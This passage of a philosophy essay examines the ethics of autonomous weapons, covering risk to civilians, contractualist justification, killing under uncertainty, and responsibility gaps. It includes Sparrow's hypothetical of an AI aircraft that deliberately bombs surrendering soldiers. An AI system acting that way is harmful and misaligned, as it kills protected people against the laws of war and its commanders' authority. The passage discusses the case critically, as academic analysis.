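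On the argument for perfection, robots are a case of F, and foreign civilians are the unlucky million. Simpson and Müller reply that robots are a case of G. Policy G is unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before, so even those who gain less have reason to accept it. H would be fairer than G for the same number of deaths, and if it were available, the Precaution Thesis would require it. Simpson and Müller think nothing like H is available in war, because a robot removes all the risk from the soldiers it replaces and only some of the risk from civilians. Refusing G on grounds of equality would mean refusing to protect anyone unless we could protect everyone. They point out that the same reasoning would have ruled out rescues such as Oskar Schindler's.

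The comparison with G holds only if the civilians become safer. Simpson and Müller use r1 for civilians' risk of unjust death when an all-human force fights, and r2 for their risk when the force includes robots. They compare the robots to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam creates a new danger because it might burst, but the villagers still benefit if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

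An autonomous weapon must therefore meet two conditions. Civilians must face less risk from it than they would from an all-human force (r2 < r1), and that risk must be as low as technologically feasible. If engineers can build a weapon that never attacks the wrong target, they must. Otherwise, Simpson and Müller say, "the best we can do is good enough".

Simpson and Müller expect some weapons to meet the conditions, most obviously in the air, underwater and in nearly uninhabited country, where there are few civilians to hit. In 2015 they thought it feasible that within a decade robots could recognise tanks and artillery by their distinctive shapes and heat signatures. They thought robots patrolling the border of eastern Ukraine for Russian tanks and artillery would then probably meet the conditions. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, thinks using such weapons against insurgents or infantry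 in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. Simpson and Müller can accept this and keep their slogan, "Regulate; don't ban", because the conditions concern particular weapons in particular places.

### Safer than what?

Armies choose to attack, whereas nobody chose the danger that a dam reduces. Suppose country B invades country A without a just cause, and B's drones kill half as many of A's civilians as its infantry would have. A farmer in A has reason to prefer the drones, but B's general can't justify them to her by saying that his infantry would have been worse, because he had no right to send either. Similarly, a mugger who swaps his knife for a stick leaves his victim better off, but the mugging is no more justifiable to her.

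Simpson and Müller could fairly reply that they offer only necessary conditions, as they say themselves. They also list other possible objections, among them that robots may make governments too willing to go to war. But this reply limits the use of r2 < r1. An army that is going to attack anyway can use the condition to choose a weapon, but meeting it doesn't give civilians a reason to accept the attack.

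Their worry about war becoming more likely also affects the comparison. Suppose that replacing soldiers with robots halves a civilian's risk in any given war but raises the chance of war from 20% to 50%. Her overall risk goes up by a quarter (from 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), so she has no reason to welcome the robots.

The colonel faces the same problem on a smaller scale. A drone that harms villagers in 20% of operations passes the test of r2 < r1 if she would otherwise have sent a platoon that harms them in 30%. If she would otherwise have held fire, her own forces would have posed no risk, and the drone adds a large one. The expected-value test avoids this problem because it compares the drone with the best alternative.

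The average risk can also fall while the risk to some civilians rises. Suppose each of a province's 100,000 civilians has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by ground troops. An army replaces the troops with drones that sometimes mistake tractors for rocket launchers. The risk falls to 1 in 5,000 for 90,000 people but rises to 1 in 250 for the 10,000 who farm. Expected deaths fall from 100 to 58 (18 + 40), but each farmer is four times as likely to be killed. This is the same problem as policy F, but within country A. Simpson and Müller write as if r1 and r2 were single numbers for all of A's civilians. Their own principle requires r2 to be lower than r1 for each civilian, or at least for each group that a regulator can tell apart.

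### More strikes, and more chances to fail

Regulators would also be mistaken to look only at errors per strike. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes with soldiers, who hit the wrong target 2% of the time. It then buys drones that err only 1% of the time, and carries out 300 strikes because the drones are cheap and put no soldiers in danger. The expected number of wrong strikes rises from two to three, so the total risk to civilians rises by half if each mistake is as deadly as before.

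Simpson and Müller's condition rules this out, since r2 is the risk from the whole force and not from one strike. But we can learn from a drone model's licence only how often it fails, not how often an army will launch it. If the error rate halves, civilians are safer only if the number of strikes less than doubles. A regulator would therefore have to limit or forecast the number of strikes. MacIntosh could answer that the extra strikes silence more batteries and save more townspeople. That may well be true, and it would count in the strikes' favour under his test, but the villagers would get no safety in exchange for their greater risk.

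Even when the error rate is low, repetition makes some failure likely. If a drone has a 1% chance of failing on each launch and the launches are independent, the chance that 100 launches all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Over 1,000 launches, it is more than 99.99%.

Repeating a launch doesn't change the result of the expected-value test, because it multiplies the gains and losses equally. If success is worth 40, hitting a farmhouse −200 and the alternative 10, launching a drone with a 1% failure rate has an expected value of 37.6, which beats the alternative by 27.6. If nothing else changes, a hundred launches beat it by 2,760. But repetition seems to matter for someone who must justify herself to each victim. The colonel who ordered one launch can tell the farmer's family that the accident was very unlikely. The general who ordered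 100 can't say this, because he should have expected about one such accident.

### Justifying a risk before anyone knows who will die

Contractualists disagree about whether this matters. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the *ex ante* view, on which people's complaints depend on their prospects before the act. On the *ex post* view, they depend on how people fare afterwards. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) illustrates the dispute with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If we choose the riskier vaccine, we should expect about 1,000 deaths, and at least one is virtually certain. On the *ex post* view, we should choose the safer vaccine, because a child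 who dies has a stronger complaint than a child who can't use one leg.

Frick would choose the riskier one. Suppose we had to treat only one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safer vaccine is worth 8 and the riskier one 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the riskier vaccine for her. The same is true of every other child, so we can justify the choice to each of them, including those who will die, because it was best for them given what we knew.

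This supports Simpson and Müller when an army's drones make every civilian safer. The general could then say the same to the farmer's family, however many launches he had ordered and however likely such an accident was over the whole campaign, because the drones put them at less risk than soldiers would have.

On the *ex ante* view, it also matters who bears the repeated risk, which the sum of expected deaths does not show. Suppose 1 drone in 100 fails, and each failure kills one person at random in a village of 200. If an army launches 100 drones near the same village, each villager has about a 1 in 200 chance of dying. If it launches one near each of 100 such villages, each villager's chance is 1 in 20,000. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but the people of the single village have a far stronger complaint.

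The argument about Ann doesn't apply when the colonel launches to protect the town, because the villagers would be safer if she held fire. Frick then compares the strongest individual claims on each side. If holding fire gives each townsperson a 5% chance of dying, and launching gives each villager a 0.1% chance, the townspeople have the stronger claims and the colonel may launch. If the drone would certainly kill one known shepherd, his claim is the strongest, even if the shelling would probably kill several townspeople.

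Frick admits that this can go too far. In another of his examples, we can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on making the mine safer for everyone else. If there are 1,000 other miners and the safety work would cut each one's risk of death from 3% to 1%, rescuing the trapped man would mean about 20 more deaths later. Frick thinks we should let him die, and he justifies this with a separate principle about people's overall well-being. So the number of lives does matter, at least when it is large enough. A contractualist colonel protecting a city would have to say how many lives are enough to override the shepherd's claim, and she can't work that out from Frick's principle of justifying acts to each person.

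Rüger's main objection is that Frick's view makes what we should do depend on whether we know who will die. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will shoot either at one thin box, killing the person inside, or at 25 thick ones, leaving those inside alive but slightly disfigured. If we can see that Zeta is in the thin box, contractualists say we should protect her, because death is far worse than a minor disfigurement. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the thin one. On Rüger's numbers, each then has a better prospect if the villain shoots the thin box (9.62 against 9.52 out of 10), so Frick's view requires us to let him. Rüger finds it absurd that Zeta should die because the boxes have been painted.

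The objection is serious in war, because commanders can choose to stay ignorant. Suppose the drone's software always mistakes a rare make of tractor for a launcher, and only one family in the district owns that make. Each family has only a small complaint until the colonel learns which of them owns the tractor, and then that family has an enormous complaint. She could keep everyone's complaints small by not looking at the tractor register. Frick has a partial answer, since he allows us to act in ignorance only when there are justifiable limits on how much we can put into finding out, so the colonel must look at the register if it would take her ten minutes. But if finding out is impossible, on Frick's view she may still treat a family she is bound to kill as if it had merely been unlucky. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* tries to avoid such results by discounting complaints according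 to objective risk rather than what we happen to know.

The *ex post* view also has a difficulty, because we could hardly build roads if a death that is bound to happen to someone always outweighed lesser burdens. Rüger prefers a version that considers how likely someone is to have the decisive complaint. On that version, the general must answer for a 63% chance of killing somebody, and the colonel for a 1% chance. This seems right, since the general decided on the whole campaign and the colonel decided on one launch. It also means that the general can't make the campaign acceptable by dividing it into 100 orders and judging each separately.

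So if the policy is justifiable, each launch can be too, even though the policy will foreseeably kill someone. An army that knows it will probably kill a family should at least set money aside for them in advance. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* view can't explain why the victims of permitted risks are owed compensation. If so, Simpson and Müller have good reason to keep their separate claim that the drone infringed the victims' rights.

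### How doubt makes a killing worse

In *Risky Killing*, Seth Lazar (2017) argues that killing an innocent person is a graver wrong, and not merely more blameworthy, when the killer thought the death more likely. On his view, if two commanders each kill an innocent farmer, the one who thought this much more likely commits the graver wrong. In Lazar's example, Allie demolishes a building for profit and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version she thought there was a 1% chance that someone was there, and in another she heard a voice and thought the chance was 80%.

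Lazar calculates that if Allie goes ahead at an 80% risk, she values avoiding an innocent person's death at no more than 1.25 times her profit, whereas at 1% the limit is 100 times. The riskier act therefore shows far greater disrespect. It also makes Bruce less secure, because his survival depends more on luck if Allie is willing to proceed at 80%. The captain who couldn't be bothered to wait an hour for a better drone showed similar disrespect. If he thought there was a 30% chance of killing a villager, he valued the villager's life at no more than about three times his own convenience.

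Lazar uses the probabilities that the person imposing the risk sincerely and sanely believes. So an officer who honestly but foolishly trusts his drone commits a less serious wrong than one who knows the danger. His trust doesn't make launching the drone permissible, and he may still be negligent.

Lazar's view fits awkwardly with Frick's. Suppose Allie thinks there is an 80% chance that one of ten people is in the building, and each is equally likely to be the one. Bruce, one of the ten, faces an 8% risk, but Lazar thinks she wrongs him just as much as if he were the only person who might be inside. By that reasoning, a commander who kills a villager does no less wrong because the victim could have been any of 200 people. Lazar calls the question tricky and says he has no settled view.

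Lazar's *In dubious battle* (2017) considers two ways in which people who believe in rights could deal with uncertainty. They could set a fixed standard of proof, like "beyond reasonable doubt", or they could build their moral principles into decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under risk. Lazar finds insurmountable obstacles to the fixed standard and thinks decision theory is more promising. In the colonel's case, this would mean treating failure as a greater moral loss the more risk she knowingly takes. Suppose the loss from hitting the farmhouse is 200 plus 1,000 times the probability of failure, instead of a fixed 200. The highest acceptable probability of failure then falls from 12.5% to about 9%. Lazar's view could therefore forbid a launch that MacIntosh's test, which keeps the loss fixed, would allow.

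In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Adil Haque (2012) argues that a soldier must, at a minimum, reasonably believe that a person is a combatant before intentionally killing them. How much more certain the soldier must be depends on the consequences of a mistake, but it must also reflect the moral difference between killing people and failing to save them. Haque rejects the "Balancing Approach", which bases the required certainty on military and humanitarian considerations, arguing that it would sometimes permit soldiers to kill people who are almost certainly civilians.

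Suppose a drone can attack a man on a roof who has a 40% chance of being a sniper. If he is, he will kill ten people. Attacking him saves four lives on average and kills 0.6 innocent people, so the attack easily passes a test that counts expected lives. Haque would still forbid it, because nobody can reasonably believe that the man is a combatant when he probably isn't. Lazar has no fixed cut-off, but he thinks the wrong of intentionally killing someone grows faster and faster as the person becomes more likely to be innocent, so he would require much more than a small surplus of lives saved to permit the attack.

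*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces Haque's test of reasonable belief with a test of the preponderance of the evidence, partly because relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. That test would also forbid the attack on the roof, and it would be easier to apply to a machine, which may have no beliefs. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, object to fixed thresholds altogether, arguing that a single threshold of certainty doesn't reflect how armies choose targets. They may be right about the practice, but Haque objects that it permits too much.

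Thresholds matter less for the colonel's drone, which finds rocket launchers with 98% reliability, than for a drone that hunts people. Haque is especially strict about targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat. Except in rare cases, he requires conclusive reason to believe that they are combatants. A drone might therefore be reliable enough to attack a crew that is firing on the town but not to attack the same men while they are asleep at home.

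Haque also requires soldiers to take whatever risk to themselves is necessary to reach the required certainty. They must then take further precautions, unless these would increase the risk to soldiers substantially more than they would reduce the risk to civilians. Haque would therefore require a precaution that adds 2% to a soldier's risk of death and takes 2% off a civilian's, whereas a test that counts both lives equally would neither require it nor rule it out.

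This gives a reason to doubt Simpson and Müller's claim that war offers no equivalent of policy H. The colonel may be able to send two soldiers to a ridge from which they can watch the village and call off the drone. This would put the soldiers at some risk but reduce the risk to the villagers. Simpson and Müller deny that armies may endanger civilians to spare their own soldiers, but their second condition concerns only what the technology can achieve. A drone could meet that condition and still endanger the village more than it would with two soldiers on the ridge.

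## The view that nobody can be blamed, and the replies

Suppose the colonel could justify the risk from her drone to every villager, and everyone who built, tested and launched it took proper care. Simpson and Müller say that if it then kills a farmer, nobody is to blame, and they find this no more troubling than a death from a properly tested drug. Other philosophers think an army should not use a weapon that can do serious wrong and leave nobody to blame.

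### An atrocity without a culprit

The best-known version of this argument is in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the bombing was deliberate. The machine understood the situation and had reasons for what it did, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge instead, and considers the designers, the commander and the machine.

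The designers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the army took on the responsibility by using it. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its designers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the designers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

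The case for blaming the commander is that she knew the machine might go wrong and sent it anyway. Armies likewise hold an officer who orders artillery fire responsible if a shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But the machine in his example chooses its own targets, and the commander's orders influence its choices without determining them. He thinks the more a machine really chooses, the less fair it is to hold her responsible.

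We could hold the machine responsible only if we could punish it, and Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer. We could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but he doubts that it would suffer in a way that would satisfy a victim's relatives, or that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person. Its destruction would then matter as much as a soldier's death, and the army would lose its main reason for building it.

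None of this shows that using the machine is wrong unless it matters that nobody is responsible. Sparrow therefore adds the premise that a just war requires us to be able to hold someone responsible for the deaths an army causes, above all for civilian deaths. He thinks we otherwise treat our enemies like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for the killing and what that person's reasons were. Courts also can't enforce the laws of war if there is nobody to prosecute. Sparrow allows that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically do so and thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

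We could blame the commander anyway, but we would risk punishing her for something she did not control. Sparrow concludes that using such a machine is unfair either to its victims or to her.

Philosophers usually trace the argument to Andreas Matthias, whose 2004 paper on learning machines gave the responsibility gap its name. Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over what such machines do to take responsibility for it. Sparrow relies on the same idea when he discusses the designers and the commander. His premise about just war turns this general problem into an objection to a kind of weapon.

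### Arming someone who is only half competent

Sparrow's argument is about a machine that is too independent for anyone else to be held responsible for its choices, but not enough of a moral agent to be held responsible itself. It doesn't apply to the colonel's drone. Sparrow says existing autonomous weapons are still like other long-range weapons that can go astray, and a drone that searches for rocket launchers is such a weapon.

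Sparrow compares such a machine to a child soldier. Children can make many decisions for themselves, so their commanders don't fully control them, but children are too young to understand the moral significance of killing. He says that when a child army kills civilians, nobody is in control and nobody is responsible for the deaths.

Simpson and Müller use child soldiers to argue for the opposite conclusion from Sparrow, who claims that we can't fairly hold the commander responsible. They think that people who arm a half-competent agent must answer for what it does. Most people would probably agree. If a warlord gives rifles to ten-year-olds and one of them shoots a prisoner without orders, we blame the warlord, even though the child made the choice.

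The warlord also wrongs the children by sending them to war, which may affect our reaction. But we would react much the same way to a commander who let an aggressive dog loose among prisoners, even though the dog chose whom to bite.

Sparrow's comparison with parents has a similar weakness. Parents stop being responsible for what their children do because the children grow up and become responsible for themselves. A machine that never becomes a moral agent never takes over that responsibility, so it is more like a child whose parents are still responsible for what it does.

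However, the warlord is to blame because arming ten-year-olds is reckless. If engineers had tested a machine thoroughly and found that it almost never attacked the wrong people, a commander who used it might still have to answer for what it did, but she would not be to blame. So the example shows that a commander can deserve blame for a killing she didn't control, but only if she delegated badly.

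### Controlling the risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and argues that the commander has enough of it. In his version of the example, an autonomous drone has orders to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it mistakes the surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets. (He thinks his argument also applies if the machine kills them deliberately.)

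He gives a strict definition of control. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

1. if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a reliable machine to bomb a particular compound at noon. She controls whether the machine bombs the compound, because it will if she gives the order and won't otherwise. But if she orders the machine to patrol a region and attack any legitimate target it finds, she doesn't control whether it bombs a particular truck, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another truck or nothing at all.

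Himmelreich points out that three tempting claims are inconsistent:

- The commander does not control the bombing of this truck.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the bombing of this truck.

Some philosophers define control more loosely, so that the commander does control the bombing. Others say people can be responsible for things outside their control, for example when the result traces back to an earlier choice, as it does with a driver who was too drunk to steer. Himmelreich holds the commander responsible for a broader outcome that she does control, that the machine goes out and bombs either some target or none, but not for bombing this particular truck.

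He supports this with the example of a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer is obviously responsible, even though he doesn't control which captive dies. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the killer's machine is certain to kill someone, while the commander's broad outcome includes missions on which the drone bombs nothing. Controlling that outcome therefore means only controlling whether the drone flies, and Sparrow never denied that commanders control that.

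Himmelreich also says, more simply, that the commander controls the risk of harm, and this is a better way to make his point. If the colonel launches her drone, the villagers face a 2% chance that it will strike the wrong object, and if she doesn't, they face no risk from it. This is true in every similar situation, so she controls the risk even by his strict definition.

Himmelreich uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, which means that other people may demand that the commander explain her decision and perhaps apologise for the harm. In his example, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the rescue is dangerous, and the climber and a ranger die. The commander has to answer for taking the risk, but may have done nothing blameworthy. Himmelreich says she is blameworthy if she was reckless or negligent, and otherwise leaves the conditions for blame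 open.

This meets some of Sparrow's demands. The colonel can tell the farmer's family that she launched the drone because the battery was shelling the town, and that she thought a 2% risk was acceptable. She may not be able to tell them why it struck their house and not another. But an artillery officer can't explain why a stray shell landed where it did either, and Sparrow doesn't think this makes artillery unjust.

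It doesn't give Sparrow a culprit, however. If the lieutenant's men shoot prisoners, they are murderers. If a machine does the same after a careful commander has launched it for good reasons, the commander has to explain herself, but nobody has committed murder. This matters because Sparrow wants courts to be able to punish war crimes, as well as wanting an explanation.

### The soldier's share of the blame

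In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman asks what happens to the blame that would have fallen on the soldier who did the killing. He disagrees with Sparrow's claim that if an agent acts autonomously, for its own ends, we can't hold anyone else responsible for what it does. Schieman argues that responsibility in war is always shared. He says no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war in this strict sense, because soldiers kill on behalf of a political community and under their commanders' direction.

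One of his examples is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq. Green and other soldiers from his platoon left their post and raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl. Green also killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Before this, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. The army had waived its rules about criminal records to let him enlist. Schieman thinks Green was fully to blame, and that his superiors were also to blame for leaving him on duty. They would have been negligent even if he had never killed anyone.

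Another example is General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American firebombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War. According to Robert McNamara, who helped plan the campaign, LeMay said they would all have been prosecuted as war criminals if they had lost. Schieman has never heard anyone suggest prosecuting the men who dropped the bombs, and he wonders what difference it would have made if the bombers had been robots. It would surely have made little difference to LeMay's guilt. But LeMay ordered the cities destroyed, whereas nobody ordered Sparrow's machine to bomb surrendering soldiers.

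Green's case is closer, since nobody ordered his crimes. Suppose the army had sent out a machine with an equally alarming record that killed the same family. The officers who sent it would be guilty of at least the same negligence, but it isn't clear that they would also take on Green's guilt for murder. If his superiors' blame is independent of his, as Schieman says, replacing him with a machine doesn't obviously add to theirs.

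Schieman could reply that a commander has to do more if her subordinate is a machine. A commander can leave some decisions to a decent lieutenant, who will refuse to shoot prisoners even if ordered to. If no such person will be present, she has to anticipate more of what could go wrong, and she is more to blame if she doesn't try. This is plausible, but it adds to the blame only for careless commanders. A commander who fulfills this heavier duty is still not to blame for murder.

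Schieman dismisses the worry that blaming the commander would be unfair. If it is unfair, he says, "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden. That may be a good reason to give commanders demanding duties, and even to expect them to resign after a disaster. But it can't make a careful commander blameworthy, because if blaming her is unfair, she doesn't deserve the blame.

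Schieman is more persuasive about how armies should treat machines of uncertain competence. The American navy's Captor mine, which entered service in the 1970s, launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. The mine had no understanding of war, but officers remained responsible for where and when they laid it. He thinks armies should treat more sophisticated machines as the law treats teenagers, who get some adult permissions but not others. For example, the navy's Aegis air defence system can fire without human approval, but the navy generally reserves that mode for last-ditch defence at close range.

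This matters for Sparrow's argument because no army has to let a half-competent machine decide what to do with prisoners. If an army does, someone chose to allow it, and that choice may well have been reckless.

### Several people acting together

Sparrow considers the designers, the commander and the machine separately and finds a reason to excuse each. Seumas Miller (2025) thinks several people can be jointly responsible for what a weapon does.

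Miller gives the example of a soldier who sees a man digging and suspects that he is burying a bomb. A remotely piloted drone films the man, analysts study the film and confirm the soldier's suspicion, the commander of the drone crew gives the order, and an operator fires. Each of them does only part of the work, but they share the end of killing the man if and only if they know that he is burying a bomb, and each has this end only because the others have it too. Miller concludes that they are jointly responsible for killing the man. He means that each person is individually responsible for the death, together with the others, not that the army is responsible as a body.

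Miller holds that machines can't share ends in this way, so they bear none of the responsibility. He assigns it to the politicians and commanders who decide to use an unpredictable weapon, and says that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew about the danger are also partly responsible.

The idea of joint responsibility is useful when several people were careless. Suppose an engineer trained the colonel's drone on too few pictures of people with their hands up, a tester skipped the trials on surrender, and the colonel didn't read the report. The drone then kills gunners who are surrendering. Each could say that the gunners would have lived if either of the others had been more careful. On Miller's account, they can't escape responsibility by blaming one another.

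Joint responsibility is less helpful if the engineer, the tester and the colonel were all careful. The drone crew shared an end, which was to kill the man if he was burying a bomb. The engineer, the tester and the colonel may have shared the end of silencing enemy batteries, but they had no shared end of killing people who were surrendering. At most they are jointly responsible for creating the risk, which is close to what Himmelreich says about the commander alone. Miller distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy, and if none of the three did anything wrong, they have no blame to share.

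Miller also suggests that armies can close gaps by redesigning people's jobs. An army could appoint an officer whose duty is to make sure that every drone model recognises surrender before anyone uses it. If he certifies a drone without testing it, and it kills prisoners, he is to blame. Before the army created the post, each person involved might reasonably have thought that testing for this was someone else's job.

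Miller would go further and prohibit weapons that no human can override, though he would permit some weapons that a human supervises. A supervisor who sees the raised hands, has time to stop the attack and does nothing is clearly to blame, even by Sparrow's standard. But a supervisor with half a second to react is not clearly to blame, and Sparrow expects that battles will often move too fast for people to intervene. He also expects armies to remove the supervisor, because machines that have to wait for a person will lose to machines that don't.

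### Accepting blame in advance

Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, discusses a 2022 proposal by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard that someone could volunteer to take the blame. They agree with Sparrow that it would be unfair to impose responsibility on people for what they could not have predicted. But they think people can fairly be held responsible if they accept responsibility beforehand, freely and with a full understanding of the risk. They call this a "moral gambit", because the person hopes nothing will go wrong but agrees to take the blame if it does.

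Taddeo and Blanchard want armies to support anyone who takes the gambit. They think armies should buy only systems whose workings people can interpret, train the people who decide whether to use them, audit those decisions, and have a procedure for putting mistakes right. They would permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because with a lethal weapon the person would be gambling with other people's lives. So they would not let the colonel take it for her drone.

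Accepting blame probably can't make a person blameworthy, even when the weapon is non-lethal. Suppose two colonels launch identical drones on the same evidence and for the same reasons. One has signed a statement accepting the blame for whatever her drone does, and the other hasn't. Both drones malfunction and injure a family. The colonel who signed was no more careless than the other, so she deserves no more criticism for launching. Similarly, a mother who confesses to her son's crime may go to prison, but she doesn't become guilty of it.

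Her signature does make some difference. It may make demoting or fining her fair, just as someone who has guaranteed a friend's loan can't complain when the bank asks for the money. It gives the family someone from whom they can demand an explanation, and if she refuses to see them, she is blameworthy for breaking her word. It is also evidence that she knew about the risk. If the risk was unjustified, she was reckless to take it, but she would have been just as reckless if she had known about it and signed nothing.

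The gambit therefore answers one of Sparrow's objections better than the other replies do. He thinks it unfair to punish an officer for what she couldn't control, but it is less unfair if she agreed to it in advance. He also says we owe it to our enemies that someone "should accept responsibility for their deaths", and a volunteer does accept it. But relatives who want to see a guilty person punished would get only a substitute. And an army that needed volunteers might pressure junior officers to come forward, and then their acceptance would not be free.

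Chomanski doubts that the gambit would work in a real army. He imagines a senior officer, Jay, who takes the gambit and loses. Chomanski thinks Jay's responsibility means little unless he faces some consequence, and that he probably wouldn't face one. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to stop an attack on its troops. It later admitted a mistake but punished nobody.

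An inquiry had found no violation of the law, so perhaps nobody in the Kabul case deserved punishment. But Chomanski thinks the case fits a pattern. He cites Amnesty International's finding that American military justice depends on soldiers reporting one another and on commanders deciding whether to prosecute, even when a case could reflect badly on the commanders. He adds that voters and politicians know too little about military affairs to put much pressure on the army, and that journalists often rely on officials for access.

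Chomanski also argues that if an army did hold people to account, they might become too cautious. He compares them to officials at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, who are blamed for approving a dangerous drug but rarely for delaying a good one. An official who led the agency's review of the first genetically engineered insulin recalled that his team was ready to approve it after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Chomanski thinks an officer might leave a life-saving weapon unused for the same reason.

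In the farmhouse example, the colonel should launch if the drone fails less than 12.5% of the time. Suppose that the damage to her own career from a failure matters as much to her as a further loss of 300. Her threshold then falls to about 5.6%, so she would refuse to launch a drone that fails 8% of the time, even though launching has an expected value of 20.8 and the alternative only 10.

Chomanski admits that soldiers may tolerate more risk than drug regulators. But he cites two international lawyers who found that, twenty years after the Srebrenica massacre, United Nations peacekeepers still rarely used force to protect civilians. The lawyers attributed this partly to peacekeepers fearing penalties for acting more than penalties for doing nothing.

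The danger of overcaution is greatest if blame depends on outcomes, as it does under the gambit. If an army blamed its officers for bad decisions, including unjustified delay, but not for bad luck, a careful officer would have less to fear from launching. But she would then not be to blame for a failure nobody could have predicted, so the gap that Taddeo and Blanchard wanted to close would remain.

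### How many lives accountability is worth

None of these replies shows that anyone deserves blame when everyone has taken proper care and a machine still does something terrible. The philosopher Linda Eggert considers the case where such a gap remains but fewer people die, and asks how much of that reduction in harm we may give up so that we can hold someone to account.

Sparrow regards a weapon as unethical if it typically leaves nobody responsible, and he makes no exception for weapons that save many lives. His premise therefore implies that we must forgo all the lives such weapons would save. Suppose that in some campaign, soldiers would wrongfully kill 100 civilians, and investigators would find a culprit for 30 of the deaths. Machines would wrongfully kill 60, and nobody would be to blame for any of them. If the army sends the soldiers, 40 more civilians die, and 30 families see someone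 held to account.

It is hard to see how the army could justify this to the civilians. If they all face the same risk, each of them is safer with the machines, and few people would accept a much higher chance of dying just so that someone could be blamed for their death. Sparrow worries that we treat people like vermin if nobody answers for their deaths. But an army that chooses the machines because they will kill fewer civilians is hardly treating them that way.

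Sparrow could reply that accountability also saves lives, because soldiers who fear prosecution take more care and armies that investigate deaths learn from them. This is true, but those lives belong in the comparison of death tolls. If the army would keep using a faulty machine because nobody had to answer for it, the machines would kill more than 60 people over time, and perhaps more than the soldiers would.

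Accountability may still have some value of its own once we have counted those lives. If the machines would kill 99 people and the soldiers 100, many civilians might accept the slightly greater risk so that a murderer could stand trial. They would be much less likely to accept it if the machines killed only 60. There is probably no exact point at which accepting more deaths becomes unreasonable, but 40 more seems far too many for the sake of holding 30 culprits accountable.

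Armies can also get much of what Sparrow wants without giving up any lives. They can name an officer who must answer for each launch, publicly investigate every wrongful death, and compensate the families. They would still lose the chance to punish a soldier for murder. The value of that chance depends on how often they would have used it, which would be seldom if Chomanski is right about military justice.

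## The view that killing people may not be delegated to a machine at all

Some critics would say that the colonel may not let her drone choose which people to kill, even if it attacked only enemy soldiers, recognised every surrender and killed fewer people than any platoon would, and even if a named officer answered for each launch. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, call this kind of objection deontological, meaning that it would count against the weapon even if using it had the best results.

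Anyone who holds this view has to explain what is new about the machine, because armies already kill people without judging them one by one. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, artillery officers shell men they never see, and a guard may have orders to shoot anyone who crosses a line. It also matters whether the objection is absolute or could be outweighed if delegation saved enough lives.

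### A human decision for each killing

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, holds that we have a duty not to give a machine the authority to initiate lethal force unless a human has judged, in each case, that using it is legitimate. He thinks the laws of war already imply this duty, because applying principles such as proportionality takes human judgment. MacIntosh reports that Asaro later added that international law requires states to respect public morality even before it is written into a treaty, and that the public expects meaningful human control over weapons.

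The appeal to public morality is the weaker part of this argument, because the duty would disappear if people got used to the machines. Sparrow also cites surveys in which people say they dislike autonomous weapons. Skerker and colleagues reply that such findings are relevant but need critical assessment before anyone treats them as decisive.

How much Asaro's duty forbids depends on what counts as a case. An officer who shells a trench judges the trench and not each man in it, so if artillery is permissible, a case can't be a single death. But then the colonel can say that all the launchers in the valley this afternoon are one case, and that she has judged it. Asaro's best answer is that the officer has information about that particular trench, while the colonel has only a description that some objects will fit. This distinguishes the drone from artillery. It also counts against landmines,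 since a soldier who lays one knows even less than the colonel about who will be hit, but many people would welcome that result.

The guard is a harder case for Asaro, because the guard sees the person he is about to shoot but his orders leave him nothing to judge. MacIntosh points out that some people in the loop already have roles so algorithmic that they have no real power to decide. If Asaro cares about judgment, the person at the trigger must be free not to pull it, and many existing rules of engagement might not allow that freedom.

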